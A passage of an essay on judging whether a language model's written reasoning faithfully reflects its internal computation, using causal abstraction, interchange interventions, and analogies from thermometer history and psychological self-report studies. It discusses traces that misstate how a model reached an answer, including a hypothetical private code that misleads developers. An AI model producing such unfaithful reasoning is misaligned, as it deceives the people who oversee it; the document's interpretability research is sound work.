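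In the egg problem, suppose the price rises to $6 a dozen and the customer wants seven eggs. The trace now goes through 50, 350 and 360. R is only a list of pairs of old events, so it gives no prediction about the new ones. "Occurs one layer before" does give a prediction, but a model that had memorised the first problem might handle this one quite differently. If the model had calculated the first answer by a general method, the same links should reappear with the new numbers.

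Meeting this last requirement is weaker evidence about a single trace than about a method. A model could calculate the price of five eggs but recall the price of seven, so the same wording would be faithful in one case and unfaithful in the other. In a related distinction, Geiger and colleagues accept that a system implements an algorithm whenever a suitable causal mapping exists, however strange, but deny that every such mapping gives a good explanation.

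Even a match that meets all these requirements may not be the only one. Chalmers notes that most physical systems implement more than one automaton, and Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. Two different accounts of the same computation could therefore both be accurate.

### Use and success

Some philosophers of mind think that a structural match makes something a representation only if a system uses the match. Nicholas Shea, a main proponent of this view, calls a correspondence exploitable only if the relation inside the system affects its processing and the corresponding relation in the world matters to its task. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) turn the idea into a causal claim in *Structural representations*, arguing that the degree of similarity between a representation and its target must affect how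 well the system performs.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's main example is the map of its surroundings that a rat is thought to have in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation. Neurons called place cells respond to particular locations, and the closer two cells' locations are, the more the cells tend to be active together. They imagine distorting the connections between these cells after a rat has learned a maze. If the rat relies on the similarity between map and maze, it should get worse at finding food as the distortion increases.

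Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the rat's success depends on the fit between its map and the maze. One could object that the map alone explains the result, since the experimenter changed nothing else. They reply that the map determines what the rat does, but not whether it succeeds, because the same altered map would help the rat in a maze altered to fit it.

Alex Morgan argued in 2014 that this kind of representation is no different from a detector. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the temperature changes, and its shapes follow the same order as the temperatures. The thermostat therefore seems to use a structural match, although few people would call the strip a map. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer that the order makes no difference to the thermostat. If the strip were altered so that its shape at 33°C was closer to its shape at 17°C than to its shape at 34°C, the thermostat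 would work as before, as long as each shape still switched the furnace correctly. Rearranging the locations on a rat's map, however, would make the map useless. They add that a rat can use its map to plan a route through a place it isn't in, whereas a detector only reacts to what is present.

Facchin continues the dispute in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, arguing that some detectors satisfy even the most demanding definition of a structural representation, Gładziejewski's own. For Facchin, detectors merely pass on an influence, like the firing pin of a gun. The pin's position is good evidence that someone has pulled the trigger, but nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger. If structural representations do no more than detectors, they are not really representations either.

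People already use written reasoning as a representation, so its accuracy doesn't depend on how this argument is settled. The requirement that something be used as a representation still helps us ask who uses written reasoning and for what.

A developer might read the egg trace to find out how the model reached 135, which works only if the trace matches the computation. The model also uses the trace if later forward passes draw on the text to produce the answer. That use succeeds when the price is right, so the trace has to match the problem, with the correct numbers for these eggs and this bag.

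A trace can have one of these matches without the other. When the model recalls all three numbers, the trace is right about the eggs but wrong about the computation, so the model answers correctly but the trace misleads the developer. If the model instead miscalculates 25 × 5 as 115 and writes that down, it gets the answer wrong, but the developer finds the error in the trace.

The model might also use its text as a thermostat uses its strip, with each written number triggering a suitable continuation regardless of how it relates to the others. A private code, like the earlier one that swapped a multiplication and a division, could then work just as well for the model, but not for the developer. What works for the model also works for the developer when the model calculates with a number it takes from the text. For example, if the model takes 125 from the text and adds 10, it uses the link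 from b to c that the developer infers.

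## Matching causal structure

A causal model is a precise way to express claims about what would have happened if one step had been different. It consists of variables and rules, and each rule gives one variable's value from the values of others. The egg trace suggests three rules: one egg costs a twelfth of the price of a dozen, five eggs cost five times as much as one, and the total is 10 cents more than the cost of the five eggs.

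An intervention holds a variable at a chosen value and suspends the rule that normally sets it, while the other rules still apply. Setting the price of one egg to 30 cents raises the total to 160 cents, but setting the total to 160 cents leaves the price of one egg at 25 cents, because no rule calculates the price from the total. In a diagram, an arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first can directly change the second.

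### Translating and running

A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are its activations, and its weights determine the rules. Geiger and colleagues ask when a small causal model H, such as an algorithm with three steps, correctly describes a detailed one L, such as a network with millions of activations. They use the theory of causal abstraction, which requires two translations. The function τ turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and the function ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. H describes L correctly if, for every permitted intervention i,

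τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

The left side means intervening on the network, running it and translating the result. The right side means translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. If the two always agree, the algorithm correctly predicts how the network would respond to any intervention that can be described in the algorithm's terms.

Run B of the multiplication example fails this test. The model got 68 by dividing 340 by 5, but wrote that 68 was 17 × 4. If an investigator changed the 340 to 400, the 68 would become 80, but in a causal model built from the text it would stay at 68.

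Agreement under interventions doesn't show where each of the algorithm's variables is in the network, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. A stronger relation, constructive abstraction, gives each variable its own group of activations. These groups don't overlap, and many activations may belong to none of them. This is one way to make Chalmers's demand for separate parts precise.

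### Two circuits with the same answers

Geiger and colleagues use two small circuits as a simplified version of the task of comparing two pairs of values. Each circuit takes four inputs, A1 to A4, each either 0 or 1. It should output 1 if the values match in both pairs or in neither, and 0 otherwise.

Circuit M computes its output C in two steps. B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4. C is then 1 if B1 equals B2. In circuit M*, D2 computes the whole answer directly from the four inputs, and C copies D2. M* also has a node D1 that is 1 if A1 equals A2, but nothing in M* depends on it.

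The circuits agree on all 16 possible inputs, so their answers alone can't distinguish them. Interventions can. With the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, the values are:

| | Circuit M | Circuit M* |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | B1 = 1, B2 = 0, C = 0 | D1 = 1, D2 = 0, C = 0 |
| Set B1 or D1 to 0 | B1 = 0, B2 = 0, C = 1 | D1 = 0, D2 = 0, C = 0 |

Suppose each circuit came with the trace "The first pair is the same, the second pair is different, so the answer is no." The trace is a faithful account of M, whose variables have those values and whose answer changes when B1 does. It is not a faithful account of M*, because "so" implies that the result for the first pair contributed to the answer, and in M* it didn't. Checking the value of D1 would not reveal this, because D1 is 1, as the trace leads one to expect.

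### Borrowing values from another run

An investigator can set B1 to 0 directly in a circuit, but nobody knows in advance which activation values in a neural network would represent "the first pair is different". An interchange intervention takes those values from another run. The investigator runs the network on a base input and on a source input for which the variable has a different value, then repeats the base run with the relevant activations copied from the source run.

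Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate this with a network whose weights they chose by hand. In a simplified version, two activations cover the first pair. One is A1 − A2 and the other is A2 − A1, with 0 in place of any negative result, so both are 0 if the pair matches. Two more activations do the same for A3 and A4. If p is the sum of the first pair's activations and q is the sum of the second pair's, the network's final number is

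|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q,

again with 0 in place of a negative result. The network answers yes if this number is 0 and no if it is positive.

For the base 1, 1, 0, 1, p is 0 and q is 1. The final number is 0.01, so the answer is no. The source is 0, 1, 0, 1. Its first pair differs, which gives activations of 0 and 1. Copying these into the base run makes p equal to 1. The formula then gives −1.98, the final number is 0, and the answer becomes yes. Circuit M also changes from no to yes when B1 goes from 1 to 0, so this swap has the same effect on the network and the algorithm.

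Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, treats this share as a measure of how faithfully the algorithm describes the network. The accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. If an investigator pairs B1 with D1 in circuit M*, swapping D1 never changes the answer, so the prediction is right only when the base and the source agree about the first pair. They agree in 128 of the 256 combinations of base and source, so the accuracy is 50% even though M* doesn't use D1.

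Investigators can test every possible swap only on toy problems, and can try only a sample on a language model. Geiger and colleagues checked every swap for their hand-built network. Their task used three possible shapes instead of 0 and 1, which gave 81 inputs, 6,561 swaps of one variable, and 531,441 swaps of both variables from separate sources.

### A trace as a causal model

Anyone can turn a trace into a causal model of the same kind. Each stated result becomes a variable. Each "so" or "therefore" becomes an arrow to a new result from the results it relies on, and the ordinary meaning of the words gives the rule for calculating the new result. In the egg trace, the variables are the price of one egg, the price of five and the total, and the rules are the three given at the start of this section. The trace is faithful, at this level of detail, if its causal model is an abstraction of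 the computation that produced the answer.

An interchange intervention could test the arrow from the price of one egg to the price of five. The base is the original question, in which a dozen eggs cost $3 and the customer wants five in a 10-cent bag. The source is a question in which a dozen cost $3.60 and the customer wants seven in a 20-cent bag, so one egg costs 30 cents and the correct total is 230 cents. The investigator takes the activations thought to carry the price of one egg in the source run and copies them into the base run.

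If the trace describes the computation correctly, the model should now calculate 150 cents for five eggs and 160 in total. A total of 135 would suggest that these activations had no influence on the answer. A total of 230 would suggest that they carried the source's whole answer and not just the price of one egg. It helps to change the number of eggs and the bag as well, because otherwise the source's whole answer would also be 160.

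A result of 135 would be inconclusive, because the words "25 cents" would still be in the text and later forward passes could get the price from them. The investigator would need to replace the activations at those words too. (Experiments that change the words themselves address a somewhat different question and are discussed later.) The model may also have reached the answer in more than one way. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that models often run several pathways in parallel while they write a trace. If a model both calculated 135 and recalled it, the recalled answer could survive the swap even though the model did perform the written calculation.

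An investigator can also estimate the arrows from the model's behaviour and compare them with those in the text. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) divide a trace into units and estimate how much each unit affects the probability of the text that follows. The number of forward passes grows only linearly with the number of units. Finding no influence of "one egg costs 25 cents" on "five eggs cost 125 cents" would be evidence against the written "so". But these arrows connect pieces of text, not events inside the network, so an investigator could not tell from them whether the model multiplied 25 by 5 or responded to the 25 in some other way.

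The approach can also be applied to models that reason in a series of internal vectors instead of written steps. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) treat each vector as a variable and intervene on one at a time.

### When an internal state represents something

The egg experiment depends on finding the activations that carry the price of one egg. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

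- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

Harding takes the criteria from widely held views in the philosophy of cognitive science and does not offer them as a strict definition. In circuit M, B1 meets all three. It indicates whether the first pair matches, the answer depends on it, and if someone sets it to 0 when the pair matches, the circuit proceeds as if the pair did not match. In M*, D1 carries the same information but fails the criterion of use.

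Showing that a model has information is much easier than showing that it uses it. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label passages of reasoning traces with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the operation from the model's activations. For Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for the best classifier given only the words. The activations therefore contain information about the operation that these word-based classifiers missed. Jeong and colleagues also showed that this signal depends on the preceding text, but that doesn't establish whether the model uses the signal to reach its answer.

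Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested information and use separately. They compared five models' activations when answering directly with their activations when answering after a trace. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and found that the two kinds of run shared many features. They then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The amount of overlap only weakly predicted the size of this effect, with above-average overlap raising the chance of an above-average effect from 50% to about 54%.

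Wang and colleagues also found that the trace never mentioned some shared features that had a large effect on the answer. But their experiment tests whether concepts affect the answer, not whether one written step led to another. A model could use the concept of price both with and without a trace and still not multiply 25 by 5.

Philosophers disagree about the third criterion, misrepresentation. Harding includes it because explanations in terms of representation should cover a model's failures as well as its successes. In one of her examples, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts criteria similar to Harding's for information and use but drops misrepresentation, on the grounds that representing and misrepresenting do not explain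 anything on their own.

Causal abstraction has its own difficulty with errors. Suppose a model calculates 5 × 25 and gets 115, but multiplies correctly in every other case. One could say that it multiplies and made a mistake, or that it correctly computes a function that equals multiplication except that 5 × 25 gives 115. The second description fits the model better, but under it the model never makes a mistake. Geiger and colleagues point out that to call something a misrepresentation, one may have to prefer a less accurate abstraction, perhaps because it is simpler and predicts more. For someone looking for the source of a wrong total, the first description is clearly more useful.

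### Every algorithm in every network

Circuit M* failed the test when the investigator paired B1 with D1, but it passes under a more complicated translation. In this translation, B1 still equals D1, and B2 is 1 if D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise. With inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, which correctly translates into B1 = 1 and B2 = 0. To set B1 to 0, we translate the state of M* into B1 and B2, change B1, and translate back. Since B1 and B2 are now 0, D1 must be 0 and D2 must differ from D1, so D2 is 1. The output becomes 1, as it does in M.

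This works for every input. The intervention on M* that corresponds to setting B1 to 0 sets D1 to 0 and makes D2 indicate whether the second pair is different. (The version printed by Geiger and colleagues sets D1 to 1 and makes D2 indicate whether the second pair is the same, which corresponds to setting B1 to 1.) The translation succeeds because it also changes D2, which controls the answer. By this standard, M* implements M, and the trace about the two pairs is faithful to both.

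Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be any one-to-one function of the activations in each layer, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task, under a few assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must have different activations for different inputs, and for each possible output, some setting of the layer's activations must produce it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable, although some networks violate them.

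The proof relies on every layer still containing enough information to identify the input. Roughly speaking, a powerful enough translation can compute the algorithm's output after a swap, then choose activations that make the network produce that output, so the translation carries out the algorithm itself. Putnam's rock had the same problem, because the machine came from the definition of the "A-like" conditions rather than from the rock.

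Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations, using small neural networks. One experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then chooses a name. They tested it on language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the larger models learned the task, but a nonlinear translation matched the algorithm to models of every size. It achieved perfect accuracy even on untrained models with random weights.

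A network with random weights cannot do the task, so it cannot have got its answer by checking the order of the names. The perfect score must have come from the translation. Sutter and colleagues also tried linear translations, which can generally rotate, reflect, stretch and skew the activations, but they allowed only rotation and reflection. These came close to perfect accuracy only on the largest model after it had finished training.

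The results on same-or-different problems were less extreme. Nonlinear translations matched the step-by-step algorithm to an untrained network with over 80% accuracy. But no translation did better than about 50% for an odd algorithm that copies the first object and then works out the answer in one step. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but it can be hard to find, and Sutter and colleagues attribute this failure to the limited size of their translation networks.

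### Restricting the translation

The simplest response is to allow only linear translations, which rules out the trick with M*. If the four possible pairs of values for D1 and D2 are plotted as the corners of a square, the translation makes B2 equal to 1 at two opposite corners and 0 at the other two. No straight line separates the corners where B2 is 1 from those where it is 0.

A restricted translation can still find the steps of circuit M in networks trained on the same-or-different task. According to Geiger and colleagues, researchers could not match these steps to separate groups of activations in such a network, but they could after rotating the activations in a layer. Most research of this kind on language models also assumes that networks encode the relevant variables linearly.

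The assumption that the translation is linear may be false. Small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols encode a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length, which a linear translation cannot separate. Geiger and colleagues knew of no nonlinear case in a large pretrained language model, but researchers who looked only for linear ones would not have found any. Sutter and colleagues noticed that the accuracy of linear translations rose along with a model's own performance, which inclined them to trust linear translations more, though they admit that they cannot justify this intuition formally. One entry in a 2025 competition used a nonlinear method, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) warns that such methods can find features that are not in the model.

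Linear translations can also find features that a model doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with an invented grammar rule, under which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". A competent model should have no mechanism for this rule, but it will probably have one direction in its activations that distinguishes men from women and another that makes a plural verb more likely. A linear translation can link these directions, so that swapping "man" for "woman" also makes a plural verb more likely. This worked in an experiment on a real model. D1 and D2 had the same roles in circuit M* as these two directions, with one carrying the information and the other controlling the answer.

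Nobody would propose the rule about women and plural verbs, so that case does little harm. Carrying in addition is more worrying, because a model might write in its trace that it carried. In 27 + 64 = 91, adding 7 and 4 gives 11, which carries a 1 into the tens. In 18 + 11 = 29, there is nothing to carry. If a model represents the carry, replacing that representation in the first sum with the one from the second should change 91 to 81. The researchers found a linear translation that reliably produced such changes in Llama 3.1 8B, although plain rotations had failed.

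They then removed the two directions that the translation had found. If the model used those directions to carry, its addition should have got much worse. Its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random directions left it at about 99.1%. This suggests that the model normally carries in some other way, though the result isn't conclusive because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The successful swaps showed that these directions *could* change the tens digit, but not that the model used them to carry without intervention.

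Allowing only linear translations can therefore exclude real mechanisms and admit false ones. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations alone, under stricter conditions, so tightening the restriction would not fully solve the problem. Removing the supposed mechanism is a useful extra check because it tests whether the model's ordinary performance depends on that mechanism.

### Testing on new inputs

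Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge a translation by whether it extends to new cases, as in their example of the child and the arrows. There is some evidence that this approach works. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a nonlinear translation on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with other names. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others (2025) that used only linear translations. Huang and others found that locating a model's causal variables helped to predict whether the model would succeed on unusual variants of a task, such as deciding whether a price in Turkish lira falls within a range.

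An investigator who relies on new inputs has to decide what counts as new. Ordinary held-out examples are too similar to the training examples. The nonlinear translations that matched untrained networks did well on held-out examples, and so did the linear one that found the false carry. More distant examples are harder to interpret. If a translation found with dollar prices fails for lira, it may have been false all along, or the model may use the algorithm only for dollars, in which case the original account is still right about dollar prices.

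To judge a single trace, such as the one for the egg question, a reader also needs to know whether the algorithm holds for that particular input. An algorithm with 90% accuracy overall may describe some runs perfectly and others not at all. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a method that separates these cases in a sample of inputs. It tries an interchange intervention in both directions between every two inputs and links them if both swaps give the predicted answer. The algorithm is a good description of the model on the groups of linked inputs, but not on the rest.

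## Judging a representation when the original is out of reach

To test whether a trace matches a network's computation, an investigator compares a description drawn from the text with one drawn from the activations. The second description may be wrong, because someone had to decide which activations represent, for example, the price of one egg. A sceptic could therefore object that the investigator has compared the trace only with another account of the computation, not with the computation itself. Scientists faced the same difficulty when they first measured temperature, as did psychologists when they tested for anxiety and when they asked people how they had reached their decisions.

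### Van Fraassen's objection

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen takes up this complaint in his 2008 book *Scientific Representation* and calls it the loss of reality. It arises because isomorphisms and homomorphisms hold between mathematical structures, and a herd of deer is not one. Scientists check a model of the herd against a data model, a set of measurements that they have cleaned up and usually smoothed into a curve. The model may therefore match the curve rather than the deer it is supposed to represent.

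Nguyen (2016), in *On the Pragmatic Equivalence between Representing Data and Phenomena*, reconstructs van Fraassen's reply and argues that it fails. Van Fraassen imagines a scientist whose model of deer population growth around Princeton fits a graph based on field researchers' counts. A philosopher asks whether the model also fits the deer. Van Fraassen answers that the scientist cannot treat these as two questions, because the graph is her own representation of the deer. If she accepted that the model fits the graph but doubted that it fits the deer, she would in effect be saying that the population has grown in a certain way and that she doesn't believe it has. That resembles "It is raining, but I don't believe it is raining", which could be true but can't sensibly be asserted.

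Nguyen objects that people can represent a thing as being a certain way without believing it is. A cartoonist who admires Margaret Thatcher can still draw her as a tyrant because he needs the fee. Likewise, a scientist can feed a graph into a model to get a prediction without believing the graph is accurate. If she does believe it, the two questions may be the same for her, but what matters then is whether she has good reason to believe it.

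Nguyen seems right about this, though part of van Fraassen's reply still holds. A scientist with good reason to trust the graph doesn't also need to compare the model with the deer themselves, and it is hard to say what that would involve, even though deer are visible. Specific doubts can replace the sceptic's general one, such as whether the field researchers missed animals at dusk or counted only where the gardens were lush. A second count at another hour would also be a representation, but it would have different weaknesses and would address the first doubt.

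An investigator can doubt a reading of a network's activations in the same piecemeal way. A reading of 25 might reflect the written words "25 cents" rather than a result the network calculated, and rerunning the network without those words would help to show which. The problem is more serious when every available method depends on the quantity in question, as was the case with temperature.

### Thermometers without a standard

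The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes the problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A set of course notes on the book, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lays it out in four steps:

1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. We cannot observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the length of a column of mercury.
3. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y).
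4. To test the law we would have to know X as well as Y, and we have no other way of finding X.

Thermometer makers once faced this problem in practice. Suppose an instrument maker marks three thermometers at the freezing and boiling points of water and divides the space between into 100 equal degrees. One contains mercury, one alcohol and one water. They agree at 0 and 100, but when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. At least two of them are wrong, and a fourth thermometer would not show whether any of them is right.

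Even the boiling point of water was hard to establish. Granados Mateo reports in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that the best thermometers of the eighteenth century differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on where water boiled. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Scientists eventually got a more reliable fixed point from steam at standard pressure.

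De Luc also tried to find out which liquid measured temperature correctly between the fixed points. He mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and calculated the temperature each mixture should have. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, a mixture that should have been at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one. Because mercury came closest, he concluded that nature had provided it for making thermometers.

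De Luc's calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms. John Dalton thought this assumption was false and the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy thought they were cooler. Each based his view on a theory of heat, and they would have needed a thermometer they could trust to settle the matter.

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault reasoned that if thermometers of a certain type give the true temperature, they must at least agree with each other. So he varied how thermometers of each type were made and compared their readings. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers work by the pressure of the air inside them, and Regnault filled them with air at different densities. Their readings stayed within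 about 0.3°C of each other up to about 340°C.

Regnault could rule out mercury without knowing the true temperature, because two different readings of the same bath cannot both be true. This assumes what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. He thinks neither logic nor experience can prove the principle. It is still much safer than De Luc's assumption, because it involves no theory of how heat behaves.

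Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his apparatus, to measure the air in some thin connecting tubes. According to NYU's notes, this was acceptable because the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly mattered. He was also testing whether the final readings agreed, and he could establish that without justifying every step that produced them.

Passing the test proves less than failing it, because instruments of the same type can share an error. Two clocks of the same make may agree perfectly while both lose five minutes a day. If two types of thermometer had each passed but disagreed with each other, Regnault would have had no way to choose between them. Something close to this happened with gases. A thermometer filled with a different gas read about 318°C when the air thermometer read about 321°C, so the agreement among air thermometers did not extend to gas thermometers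 in general.

Agreement between instruments of different types is better evidence, because they are less likely to share an error. Granados Mateo describes how Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical device made of bismuth and copper. All of them gave about −40°C, although none was securely established on its own. A similar comparison counted against the potter Josiah Wedgwood, who measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. By Chang's account, as quoted in NYU's notes, each of the methods his critics used was as poorly established as his, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

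The theory came later, when William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, defined temperature in terms of thermodynamics, without reference to any particular substance. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, he and James Joule then showed by experiment that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this scale for practical purposes. Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration, in which scientists use standards they know to be imperfect to make better ones.

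When Regnault's test is applied to written reasoning, the principle of single value holds only for accounts of the same run. If a model answers the egg question ten times and the ten traces describe three different methods, most of the traces are not necessarily unfaithful, because the model may have used different methods in different runs. Even differing accounts of the same run can both be partly right. If the model both calculated and recalled the answer, one account could mention the calculation and the other the recall.

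### Tests for things nobody can observe

An employer can check a typing test against how well people type, but psychologists often design tests for attributes that have no such criterion, such as anxiety or intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain how to validate such tests. They call a postulated attribute such as anxiety a construct, and a test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct.

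Much of the evidence consists of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two measures rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no such relation. In Cronbach and Meehl's invented example, scores on a test correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students mind failing. In further studies, the scores correlate .45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is and .55 with how badly he works after painful electric shocks, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results fit a theory of anxiety better than a theory of ambition.

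Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, a set of laws that connect the construct to observable things and to other constructs. The construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and correct predictions support the test. When a prediction fails, the test, the other measure or the theory may be wrong, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

The network can also justify correcting the standard it started from. Cronbach and Meehl note that people first judged heat by touch and accepted the thermometer partly because it roughly agreed with touch. Its readings proved so much more regular that people now trust them over touch. Similarly, Alfred Binet's intelligence test was accepted because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions, but psychologists later trusted the scores over the teachers. A method of reading activations might likewise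 be accepted because it mostly agrees with traces, and later give researchers reason to say that a particular trace is wrong.

This approach is demanding. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that many psychologists use the term "construct validity" but few validate their measures, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Researchers also have to share the same network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Researchers who mean different things by "faithful" may likewise draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

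A correlation between two measures may also come from the way people took them and not from the thing measured. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, propose measuring several traits by several methods and looking at all the correlations together. Suppose investigators want to know two things about each of several hundred answers from a model: how far it relied on calculation instead of recall, and how unsure it was. A judge rates both from the trace, and a classifier estimates both from the activations. The results, which are invented, look like this:

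| | Calculation, by judge | Doubt, by judge | Calculation, by classifier | Doubt, by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation, by judge | (.90) | | | |
| Doubt, by judge | .70 | (.88) | | |
| Calculation, by classifier | .35 | .30 | (.85) | |
| Doubt, by classifier | .28 | .33 | .60 | (.86) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well each measure agrees with itself when repeated. The judge and the classifier agree at .35 on calculation and .33 on doubt. Those two figures alone would look like modest support for both methods.

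The other correlations undermine this. Campbell and Fiske require the agreement about a trait to exceed the correlation between measures that share neither trait nor method. The .35 here barely does, since the judge's rating of doubt correlates .30 with the classifier's estimate of calculation. They also require it to exceed the correlation between different traits measured by the same method, and it falls far short of the judge's .70 and the classifier's .60. (A further requirement concerns the pattern of correlations among traits and needs at least three of them.) Perhaps the judge gives long traces high marks for everything, and the classifier also responds to length. The .35 would have been much better evidence if the .70 and .60 had been close to .10, and the .30 and .28 close to 0.

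Campbell and Fiske reprint results from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same four traits. Ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with ratings of honesty, but only .13 with the test's measure of courtesy. The children's ratings evidently reflected a general opinion of each classmate much more than anything the test could detect.

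### What people report about their own thinking

People's accounts of their own thinking are the closest precedent for written reasoning, because they too are fluent descriptions of a process that the listener can't see. Nisbett and Wilson argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. On their view, someone who explains a choice is usually inferring a plausible cause.

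In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. (The researchers had been trying to influence shoppers with smell, which did not work.)

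In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When they later had to name a detergent, those who had seen that pair were more likely to name Tide. Across eight such cues, the average share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. Students said they had thought of Tide because it was the best-known brand or because they liked the box. About a third agreed, when asked, that the word pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some words nobody said so, and for others far more students said so than the cue could have influenced.

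Nisbett and Wilson also describe an older experiment by Norman Maier (1931). People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for someone holding one to reach the other. When they got stuck, Maier set a cord swinging by brushing against it. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. When he pressed them about how they got the idea, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. Everyone in this group credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

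These results show that reports can be wrong. To find out where reports come from, Nisbett and Wilson compared them with the guesses of outsiders. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five factors, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged her in four respects and said how each factor had affected their judgements. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how such factors would affect their own judgements. The researchers took a factor's true effect to be the difference it made to the readers' average judgement.

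| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The readers were right about what had affected their judgement of the applicant's intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of .98. For the other judgements, the readers' reports were almost unrelated to the true effects. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups used the same common theories, which happen to be correct for intelligence. They propose that a true report should count as a sign of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer given a general description of the situation.

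This is the paper's most useful idea for anyone judging a trace. A trace that correctly reports a division by 12 in the egg problem may only reflect how people usually solve such problems. But the experiment has weaknesses. It tested five factors, so each correlation rests on five pairs of averages. Each woman read only one version of the file, so nobody knows what influenced any one of them. If the spilled coffee made some readers like the applicant more and others less, the average effect could be close to zero even though every reader reported her own reaction correctly. Other psychologists later reanalysed the data and found evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes.

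*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective, and argues that demand characteristics (cues from which participants work out what an experimenter expects) could explain their own data. A shopper may praise the knit of a stocking because "it was on the right" sounds foolish, and Nisbett and Wilson admit that this is possible. The article also objects to the comparison with observers, since subjects and observers may both be giving the answer that seems to be expected. If so, their agreement is little evidence about whether subjects have access to their own cognitive processes.

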